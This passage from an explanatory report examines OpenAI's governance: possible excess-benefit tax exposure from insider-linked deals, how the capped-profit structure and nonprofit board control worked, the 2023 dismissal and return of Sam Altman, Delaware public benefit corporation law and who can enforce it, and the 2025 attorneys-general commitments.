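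All four leaders are probably disqualified persons. Altman, D'Angelo and Taylor are directors of the Foundation. Brockman left its board in November 2023, but the Cerebras contract came well under five years later.

Cerebras, Helion and Sierra each count as a disqualified person only if Foundation insiders together hold more than 35% of the company's votes. Helion might be close to that threshold. If Altman's $1.7 billion stake was measured at the company's value before the proposed deal, he owned roughly 30% of it, though his share of the votes could be different. Other insiders' holdings also count, and Brockman had stakes in two companies that Altman backed. If a company is below the threshold, the IRS could still argue that an overpayment indirectly benefited insiders by raising the value of their shares, but it would have to prove how much they gained.

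A conflict of interest does not by itself break section 4958. The IRS would also have to show that OpenAI paid too much or received too little:

- For Cerebras, it would compare the contract with what other suppliers charged for similar computing power.
- For Sierra, it would check whether Taylor's company got better terms than other partners.
- The Helion proposal could create an excess benefit only if OpenAI invested, and a price six times the previous valuation would then need strong support.

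Section 4958 also applies to insiders' pay, including pay from a controlled company. The Oversight Committee's letter cites a Reuters report that Brockman held an OpenAI stake worth nearly $30 billion. If the stake was reasonable pay when OpenAI granted it, its later growth doesn't make it an excess benefit. It is harder to say whether the 2025 restructuring gave insiders something new by removing the caps on their returns. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, filed a 39-page complaint with the IRS in July 2025, before the restructuring closed. According to AI CERTs, a weak source, the group estimated that insiders could gain more than $20 billion.

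In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI rejected the general charge. Its lawyers wrote that OpenAI had to give employees a share in the company's success to compete for talent, and that private benefits for employees and investors didn't amount to inurement. They added that the charity had received fair market value, based on an independent valuation, when it transferred assets to the capped-profit company in 2019. They also said OpenAI had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy after the board briefly fired Altman in 2023.

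OpenAI made those arguments before it signed the Cerebras contract, so they don't address whether that price was fair. The Foundation's 2024 return, which Altman signed, also predates the contract. On it, the Foundation answered "No" when asked about excess benefit transactions and said it monitored compliance with its conflict policy. Steinberg told Beaty that regulators often defer to a board's business judgment, but only if its members don't stand to gain. It would therefore help OpenAI to show that directors with no stake in Cerebras approved the contract.

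Several officials have raised questions about possible conflicts of interest at OpenAI, but none of the bodies involved can impose the tax in section 4958. In May 2026, the Oversight Committee asked OpenAI for a briefing and for records of its conflict policies and audit committee since 2015. Six Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to review Altman's dealings, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* (2026). The critics' report card later put the number of attorneys general at ten. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, asked California's attorney general to examine whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures in the Cerebras deal, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026).

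An ordinary company faces no equivalent tax. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI when SpaceX bought xAI, and the main legal check on the price was the duty that SpaceX's directors and controlling stockholder owed to its other investors. OpenAI Group's directors also owe duties to investors, but the charity's control adds a federal penalty for unfair deals, which most of OpenAI's rivals don't face.

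### How the IRS enforces the rules

The IRS can audit the Foundation, tax its insiders, negotiate a settlement or revoke its exemption. Competitors, donors and members of the public generally can't sue to make the IRS act. In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), the Supreme Court held that poor patients lacked standing to challenge an IRS ruling that let hospitals keep charitable status while offering less free care. State attorneys general can enforce their states' charity laws against similar conduct, but they can't decide federal tax status. OpenAI's lawyers noted in 2025 that California's attorney general had left that question to the IRS.

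The IRS audits very few charities. The Government Accountability Office found that the IRS examined 0.71% of exempt organizations' returns in 2013, down from 0.81% two years earlier, and later rates have been well below that. The IRS also lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, warned that the "depleted budgets" of state and federal regulators would make it hard for them to act effectively. An organization as large and controversial as the Foundation is more likely than most to be audited, but it could also afford a long legal fight.

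Outsiders may never learn whether the IRS has acted. A charity's annual returns and application for exemption are public, but federal law makes audits and settlements confidential, so the IRS can't tell the Midas Project what it did with the complaint. The public would normally find out about an investigation only if the Foundation disclosed it, the case went to court or the IRS revoked the exemption.

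Revoking the Foundation's federal tax exemption would cost the Foundation much more than the company. If the Foundation then sold $10 billion of stock, it could owe up to $2.1 billion in federal tax, money it would otherwise have kept for charity. OpenAI Group would pay the same taxes as before, and revocation would not by itself take away the Foundation's power to choose the company's directors.

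## Did OpenAI's capped-profit structure give its nonprofit board real control?

The capped-profit structure gave OpenAI's nonprofit board legal control over the business, including the power to dismiss its chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but agreed to take him back four days later, because most of the staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered to hire them.

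### The 2019 structure on paper

OpenAI created the capped-profit company in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2019) wrote that no existing legal structure let it raise enough capital while serving that mission.

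The for-profit company began as a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, and later became OpenAI Global, LLC. The charity's managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, had "the power to control and govern the for-profit subsidiary", according to a 2023 version of OpenAI's website quoted in a May letter to the attorneys general (Not For Private Gain, 2025). Investors and employees were entitled to a share of the returns but had no say in who ran the managing company.

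In its operating agreement, the company told investors that its duties to the mission and to OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The same wording appears on the first page of the agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), an affiliated company through which employees held interests in the business. That agreement adds that the company might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash flow in research. An investor who sued OpenAI for delaying a lucrative product for safety reasons would have had a weak case.

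Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the charity's directors had to serve its mission and that the charity's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted this testimony in an earlier letter. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Because the directors controlled the company, the attorneys general who could enforce the directors' duties also had indirect oversight of the business.

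Microsoft's contracts limited the board's control. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, it gained approval rights over "Major Decisions", according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire found among exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution. They required approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. The board could therefore run the business but could not restructure or merge it without Microsoft's consent. Also in 2019, OpenAI publicly said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a dangerous race.

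The board's one important power over Microsoft was to declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, which would end Microsoft's access to later models. But Crouse wrote that the companies might have agreed to define AGI, for the purposes of their contract, as a product that generates $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, the board could not have used the power to stop a dangerous model that had not yet made much money.

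### How the cap worked

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. As TechCrunch explained at the time, the cap would affect a $10 million investment only after it had returned $1 billion. The charity would receive everything above that.

OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Altman said in 2021 that the cap for new investors was in single digits. Evidence from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit also suggests a single-digit cap. GeekWire reported that in January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent his board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money.

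The multiple makes a large difference to the charity. The table shows how a $10 million investment would be split at multiples of 100 and seven.

| Return without a cap | Investor's share at 100 times | Charity's share at 100 times | Investor's share at 7 times | Charity's share at 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $50 million | $0 |
| $200 million | $200 million | $0 | $70 million | $130 million |
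| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $70 million | $930 million |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $70 million | $1.43 billion |

A cap of 100 times the original investment may never take effect. If an investor's $10 million bought 1% of the company and later investors did not dilute that share, the company would have to pay its owners $100 billion before the investor reached the cap. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she wasn't sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also expected Microsoft to earn far more by selling cloud computing to OpenAI, and the cap did not cover that revenue.

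Press reports in 2023 said that OpenAI had agreed to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, and a footnote in Smith's memo showed the same increase. Compounded, it would have raised Microsoft's $92 billion cap to about $110 billion in 2025 and $191 billion in 2028. An investment that starts below its cap and grows by less than 20% a year would never reach a cap rising at that rate, so the charity would receive no excess from it.

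Even so, the lower caps might eventually have mattered. In October 2025, OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, which made Microsoft's stake of about 27% worth roughly $135 billion, more than the $110 billion in the memo's projection for that year. The comparison is imperfect, because the cap applied to money paid out, while the $135 billion was the market value of stock that no longer had a cap. But it suggests that investors had begun to expect profits large enough for the caps to limit their returns.

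### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, three of the six members of the charity's board worked for the company: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

Some directors had long doubted whether they were getting the information they needed. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning" in her deposition. Altman replied that the board had discussed a chat product for months and that the launch was a research preview of existing technology, but he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about it.

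Sutskever testified that he had spent a year gathering proof of Altman's alleged dishonesty, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In recorded testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), former chief technology officer Mira Murati said her concern was that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

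The board also seems to have had few staff of its own. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the charity before March 2026, though he didn't run the charity and may have been unaware of some. A board without its own staff has to rely on the executives it supervises for information about their work.

On November 16, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman told Murati that they would make her interim chief executive. They dismissed Altman at noon the next day and removed Brockman from the board. Their announcement, published by OpenAI (2023), said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. It gave no examples. Murati told Microsoft the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard it. Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, had resigned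 by that night.

Microsoft had no seat on the board, but by Saturday evening it had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. The money would have matched employees' pay and the equity they had not yet earned. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Nadella announced that night that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

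Sutskever confirmed that the remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said he was not excited about the idea. Under the 2019 terms, the board probably could not have completed the merger without Microsoft's approval.

By Monday, most of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter telling the board to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Press reports put the final count at more than 700 of about 770 employees. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Fortune, 2023). In 2026 he testified that he had changed sides because he feared the company would otherwise collapse, according to CTech. He also disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he also had a large financial interest in its survival.

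Many employees also had money at risk. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Under the Aestas agreement, members could not sell their interests without the company's consent, so a sale organized by the company was a rare chance to sell. Interests vested over four years, and members who left lost the unvested part. Microsoft's offer to match employees' equity removed much of the financial loss from leaving. Employees may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the lack of explanation, and it is impossible to tell from the number of signatures which motive mattered most.

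While negotiating his return with the directors on Tuesday, November 21, Altman sought Microsoft's views on new directors. According to GeekWire, Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's Smith had called him "too risky". Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored those views.

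That night OpenAI announced Altman's return as chief executive, with a board of D'Angelo, Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with a new member, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested the previous November.

### What the outside review found

In December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, and that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

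The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also criticized the board for acting quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. The firm found that the board had not expected to destabilize the company.

The review is good evidence that the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, because the new board had no obvious reason to exaggerate its predecessor's authority. Its account of the motives deserves more caution, because the committee represented a board that took office as part of the deal to bring Altman back, and outsiders can't check the summary against the interviews and documents.

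### Why did the board back down?

One explanation is that the board controlled the company's legal entities but not the employees or computing power that made them valuable. The employees could resign. Microsoft supplied the computing power and held a license to OpenAI's technology, so it could have hired them and continued much of the work. If the board had refused to reinstate Altman, it might have kept control of a company with few researchers and no new funding.

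If this explanation is right, a later structure will fail in the same way when it gives a charity or trust the right to choose directors but leaves employees and suppliers free to follow the management. To hold out in a dispute, the overseers would need staff support, reliable computing power and enough money. OpenAI now buys computing from several providers, which reduces its dependence on Microsoft. But its employees hold stock with no cap on its value, so a decision that lowered the share price could cost them more than it would have in 2023.

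Another explanation is that the board handled a lawful decision badly. It gave Murati less than a day to prepare and told employees almost nothing about its reasons. Nadella called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city" and said he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. If the board had documented its case and briefed senior staff, more of them might have supported it.

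If poor handling was the main cause, a better-prepared board could use the same legal powers effectively. OpenAI's reforms in March 2024 fit this view. They included new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a board committee on the company's mission and strategy. These changes could help directors learn about problems and explain their decisions, but they don't give employees a reason to stay if Microsoft or another company offers to match their equity.

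Some observers draw few lessons for AI safety from the episode because the board wasn't trying to stop a dangerous model. Shear wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and WilmerHale agreed. On this view, employees who defended Altman in a dispute about trust might side with the board if it blocked a release and published evidence that the model was dangerous.

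McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and worried about their oversight of the company when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether a model is safe to release, so the dispute was relevant to safety even though no particular product caused it.

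The board's control most likely failed because employees and resources could leave. Poor communication helps explain why the board lost support so quickly, but the employees' financial interests and Microsoft's offer would have put pressure on even a well-prepared board. The episode is weaker evidence about how much control the board would have had in a clear safety emergency, because nobody knows how employees would have reacted to one. It does show that a board can be unable to make its decision last even when its legal power is undisputed.

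### The removal of the caps

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to end the capped-profit structure. Altman later wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Investors also wanted the change, and a funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing it by the end of 2025.

Microsoft's 2019 approval rights now gave it a strong position. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered the conversion to a PBC. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A preliminary agreement in September 2025 gave Microsoft a 32.5% stake, which new investment had diluted to about 27% by the time the restructuring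 closed on October 28.

When ordinary stock replaced the capped interests, the OpenAI Foundation gave up its right to all profits above the caps. It received a 26% stake and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would require average growth of about 17% a year.

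Whether this was a good trade for the Foundation depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the old caps totaled $1 trillion, and ignore the warrant, later dilution and any capped interest the charity itself held. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion over its lifetime, the Foundation would have received nothing under the old structure and would receive $260 billion under the new one. If OpenAI paid out $2 trillion, the Foundation would have received $1 trillion under the old structure and would receive $520 billion under the new one. The Foundation would receive the same amount under either structure if total payouts were about 1.35 times the total of the caps.

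The Foundation therefore does better under the new structure if OpenAI is moderately successful, and worse if its profits far exceed the caps. OpenAI designed the caps for that second case. In 2019 it wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees.

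## What does public benefit corporation status require, and who can enforce it?

OpenAI wrote its own rules for its capped-profit company, but the public benefit corporation (PBC) that replaced it is a standard legal form that Delaware's legislature created in 2013. The law leaves a PBC's directors almost entirely free to decide how to weigh the company's public purpose against profit. Only stockholders who own enough shares can sue over how the directors balance the two.

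### The duties in Delaware's statute

Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) are in sections 361 to 368 of its General Corporation Law. According to Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit can be any good effect on people, communities or interests other than stockholders, or a reduction in harm to them. The statute's examples include artistic, medical, religious and technological effects. No official has to approve the chosen benefit.

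Section 365 requires a board to balance stockholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit, but it does not set how much weight each should receive. An AI developer's board could devote 30% or 1% of the company's computing power to safety research and defend either figure as a balance.

The same section protects directors when they do this balancing. They satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a director whose wealth depends on the share price can still vote on whether to release a model early.

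Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance the three interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith by a director who has no conflict of interest. Delaware law lets charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most Delaware companies' charters do, but no charter can excuse disloyalty or bad faith. A stockholder who proved that a PBC's board had neglected the company's public purpose might therefore get a court order but no money from the directors.

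At least every two years, a PBC must also send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must cover the board's objectives, the standards it chose to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. Because the board chooses the standards, a developer could measure progress by the number of safety papers it published and report success while its models became harder to control. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws say so.

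### Who can sue

The intended beneficiaries of a PBC's purpose can't enforce it. Under section 365, directors don't owe a person a duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's charter refers to the long-term benefit of humanity, but a member of the public could not sue on that basis if the board abandoned safety research. A PBC also doesn't hold charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, although a charity that controls a PBC does.

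Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and under section 367 the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

At Anthropic's offer price of $83, stockholders need about 24,100 shares to meet the $2 million threshold. The company raised more than 40,000 times that threshold in its offering. If the share price doubled, they would need only about 12,050 shares. OpenAI Group is not listed, so its stockholders need the full 2%. At the $852 billion valuation reported in May 2026, that was about $17 billion of stock, which few holders other than the Foundation, Microsoft and the largest investors could assemble. If OpenAI goes public, the threshold will drop to $2 million.

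A pension fund or a well-funded advocacy group could easily meet the threshold at Anthropic. But a stockholder who brings a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, must normally have owned stock when the disputed conduct took place. A group that bought its shares after a scandal usually could not bring a derivative suit over it.

Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied the ownership test only to derivative suits, which left room to argue that a smaller stockholder could sue in their own name. The legislature removed that argument in 2020 by extending the test to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

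### What a stockholder has to prove

A Delaware case from July 2026 shows how hard these suits are to win. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025. Two investment funds that held about a quarter of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt offered $20 million in new financing. In return, they wanted the right to convert their debt into stock at a low price, which would raise their stake to nearly 85%. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's 2021 funding round. Stockholders with more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

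Holders of nearly 30% of the stock sued the committee. Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed the case before trial (*Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, 2026). The plaintiffs conceded that the directors had no conflict of interest, but complained that the committee hadn't searched hard enough for a better offer. Cook pointed out that this complaint concerned only the stockholders' money. To show that a PBC's directors were uninformed, plaintiffs also had to address the other interests the directors must balance.

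The plaintiffs later argued that the record contained no evidence of balancing. Cook replied that they had to allege facts, and that they could have used their right to inspect the company's records before suing but chose not to. The committee therefore won without having to show that it had ever discussed international students.

If Anthropic's board halved the company's safety budget to increase profit, investors who wanted to challenge the decision would be wise to demand the board's minutes first. Their suit would probably fail if the minutes showed that the directors had read a paper on the risks and discussed it. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. This advice may lead directors to think about the public purpose more often, but directors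 could also use it to protect almost any decision from challenge.

### How a company leaves the status

In 2020, Delaware made PBC status easier to adopt and to drop. The 2013 law had required holders of 90% of the shares to approve an ordinary corporation's conversion to a PBC, and the state cut that to two-thirds in 2015. Dropping PBC status also required two-thirds. Before the 2020 change, stockholders who opposed a conversion had appraisal rights, meaning they could have a court set a fair price for their shares and take the cash.

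The 2020 amendments removed these special rules. A PBC can now give up its status the way a company makes most other charter changes, through an amendment that the board proposes and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve. It can also merge into an ordinary corporation. A company may set stricter requirements in its charter, but the statute doesn't require it to.

Lawrence Cunningham, a corporate governance scholar at the University of Delaware, called the PBC "a clear and durable vehicle" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Its durability now depends mainly on who holds the votes. Anthropic says that a company its co-founders organized has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Unless the charter requires more, those votes would be enough to end Anthropic's PBC status once the board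 proposed it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of that board. At OpenAI Group, special charter terms give the Foundation a say in that decision.

The amended section 363 still bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC. The OpenAI Foundation is such a nonprofit, so it could not merge into the company it controls.

### For-profit status and B Corp certification

Delaware's statute defines a PBC as a "for-profit corporation", and federal consumer and tax law treat it as one.

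People often confuse PBCs with B Corps. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) explains that "B Corp" is a certification that the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. A B Corp may or may not be a PBC under state law. The online marketplace Etsy was a certified B Corp but an ordinary corporation, and in 2017 it let its certification lapse rather than change its legal form. B Lab can refuse to recertify a company that performs badly, whereas Delaware doesn't test a PBC's performance.

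### xAI's time as a benefit corporation

More than 40 states have some version of the public benefit corporation, and most call it a benefit corporation. Elon Musk chose Nevada's version for xAI. State records in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023) show that X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023. Peterson later became the first to report that it was a benefit corporation, in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*.

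Nevada required more disclosure than Delaware does. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI's stated aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", and each year an outsider had to assess its compliance and xAI had to publish a report. Laws of this kind usually require no outside audit, and the company instead measures itself against a standard written by an independent body. Even so, an annual public report would have given xAI's critics something to check.

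xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024, after 14 months at most. No benefit report from that period has come to light, and no more than one or two could have fallen due. The company did release its Grok chatbot and the weights of its first model, but neither was an account of its effect on society.

xAI gave no public reason for the change. It announced a $6 billion funding round the same month, though nothing public connects the two events. As MediaPost noted, Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time, and his complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Many states require a two-thirds vote to give up benefit status, which is seldom a serious obstacle in a private company with a dominant founder. A listed company such as Anthropic would at least have to tell the market.

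### Does the status change what companies do?

There is little direct evidence, partly because nobody has a full list of benefit corporations. The Grunin Center found close to 7,000 in the 13 jurisdictions whose public records it could verify. Colorado had 3,057 of these, but only about 1,000 were in good standing. Delaware, where both OpenAI Group and Anthropic are incorporated, publishes no list, so researchers can't draw a random sample of its PBCs. The reports that Delaware PBCs must produce go only to stockholders.

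In 2026, the law firm Weil described Delaware case law on PBC directors' duties as scarce, even though nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs had listed their shares or planned to soon. The MPower plaintiffs wanted to protect their investment, not the company's mission, and no reported Delaware decision appears to have ordered a PBC to give its public purpose more weight. Directors may be striking a reasonable balance, or few stockholders may want to spend money on a suit they would probably lose.

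In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for the public reports of 100 benefit corporations in states that required them. Fewer than one in ten had complied. Most were small companies and the laws were new, so this is weak evidence of how a listed developer with a large legal department would behave. But it suggests that a reporting duty has little effect when no one enforces it.

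A company can fully comply with the requirements for a public benefit corporation (PBC) and still promise very little. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the charters of the most economically significant PBCs and concluded that most of the purpose statements were too vague to have legal force or to serve as a reliable check on conduct. Anthropic's stated purpose is also vague, and it is difficult to name a product launch that it would clearly forbid.

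Investors don't seem to mind PBC status. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) found that about 300 PBCs raised more than $2.5 billion in private investment from 2013 to 2019, some of it from conventional venture capital firms. In 2021, stockholders of the listed software company Veeva Systems approved its conversion to a PBC with about 99% of the votes cast. Anthropic later raised a record sum as a PBC. Investors may believe that a public mission is good for business, or they may expect the status to cost them nothing. These figures can't show which explanation is right, because they include no comparison with similar companies that aren't PBCs.

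The AI industry's closest thing to a test of benefit corporation status came in early 2026, when the Pentagon offered Anthropic and OpenAI substantially similar contracts that gave it wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed with an additional limit of its own and maintained that its contract had stronger guardrails than the one Anthropic had been negotiating. The Grunin Center concluded that the benefit corporation form "did not function as a governance constraint in this case". Two companies are a very small sample, and their purposes are worded differently. But both boards could defend their choices under section 365, which suggests that the companies' leaders, rather than their legal form, accounted for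 the difference.

### Permission without compulsion

Critics argue that PBC status allows directors to spend money on safety but doesn't require them to. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, makes this argument about AI developers. Its title comes from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a listed company avoids a profitable but harmful practice, and a bidder who plans to adopt it offers a high price for the company's shares. Each small stockholder knows that their own decision won't determine the outcome, so even those who dislike the practice sell. Directors who foresee this may adopt the practice themselves to keep control.

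According to the chapter, PBC status does little to stop such drift. The people a company harms have no right to sue, and the stockholders who can sue face judges who defer to the board. The status may also be nearly redundant, because courts already defer to directors of ordinary corporations who make careful decisions without conflicts of interest. For example, Google, part of an ordinary corporation, decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after its employees protested.

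The chapter also argues that the main pressure on AI developers comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold equity, like those whose pressure helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023. It concludes that PBC status probably wouldn't have prevented drift at OpenAI. That seems right, because a board's legal freedom to put safety first doesn't stop employees from leaving.

Defenders of the form can reply that permission to balance profit against other interests matters most for decisions an ordinary board has no discretion to make. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to benefit stockholders in the long run. They can usually find a business reason for safety spending, such as avoiding lawsuits. But if they admit that stockholders will never recover the cost, they risk being sued. In a 2010 suit against Craigslist's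 directors, a Delaware judge rejected a defense based on the company's community mission.

| Board's decision | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a model for safety tests, and give a business reason | Courts defer | Courts defer |
| Delay it, and admit that stockholders will never recover the cost | Open to challenge | Courts defer if directors are informed and disinterested |
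| Release it without the extra tests | Courts usually defer | Courts defer if directors are informed and disinterested |
| Sell control to a lower bidder with a better safety record | Probably a breach of duty | Allowed if directors are informed and disinterested |

The status makes the most difference in the last row. When directors of an ordinary corporation sell control of it for cash, they must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule from the 1986 case *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes*. Cook held in the MPower case that this duty doesn't apply to directors of a PBC, because it conflicts with their duty to balance other interests. According to Greco and Guarnera, this was the first written decision on the question.

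Suppose one company bids $100 a share for an AI developer and plans to close its safety team, while another bids $90 and promises to keep it. A PBC's board could choose the lower bid for the public's sake, whereas an ordinary corporation's board that did so would probably lose in court. Some uncertainty remains, because Cook is a trial judge and left open whether judges should examine a PBC's sale more closely than its everyday decisions. The PBC's board could also take the $100 bid, and if it recommended a merger at $90, the stockholders could usually vote it down.

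## What did the attorneys general obtain from OpenAI in 2025, and has it been enforced?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained about 20 commitments from OpenAI in October 2025. Under these commitments, the charity still chooses the company's directors, and a committee of the charity can stop a model's release. OpenAI has met the deadline for adding a director who serves only the charity. Both states opened investigations in 2026, and California sued. But the laws cited on the cover of California's complaint apply to any business, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI has kept the 2025 agreement.

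### Why OpenAI needed two states not to object

OpenAI's charity controlled the business and held valuable rights to its profits, so an attorney general who thought the charity was giving up too much could have asked a court to block the restructuring, even though OpenAI didn't need a license for it. SoftBank's funding depended on completing the restructuring by the end of 2025, and a lawsuit might have lasted past that deadline. New investors also wouldn't have wanted stock that a judge might later award to the charity.

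Delaware has authority because the charity is incorporated there. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identified as "all of humanity". California's charity law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. In the agreement published by the California Attorney General's Office (2025), OpenAI accepted that its charity operates and holds charitable assets there, which would make it hard for OpenAI to argue later that California has no authority over the charity.

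### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 closing

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on October 9, 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, a PBC would run the business, while the charity would hold a minority stake and hire staff to work on health care, education and science. Press reports in January 2025 put the proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's most recent valuation, or 9% of the valuation it was then seeking from investors.

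Under the plan, the attorneys general would also have lost most of their oversight of the business. They supervise charities, and this charity would have had no more say over the company than any other minority stockholder.

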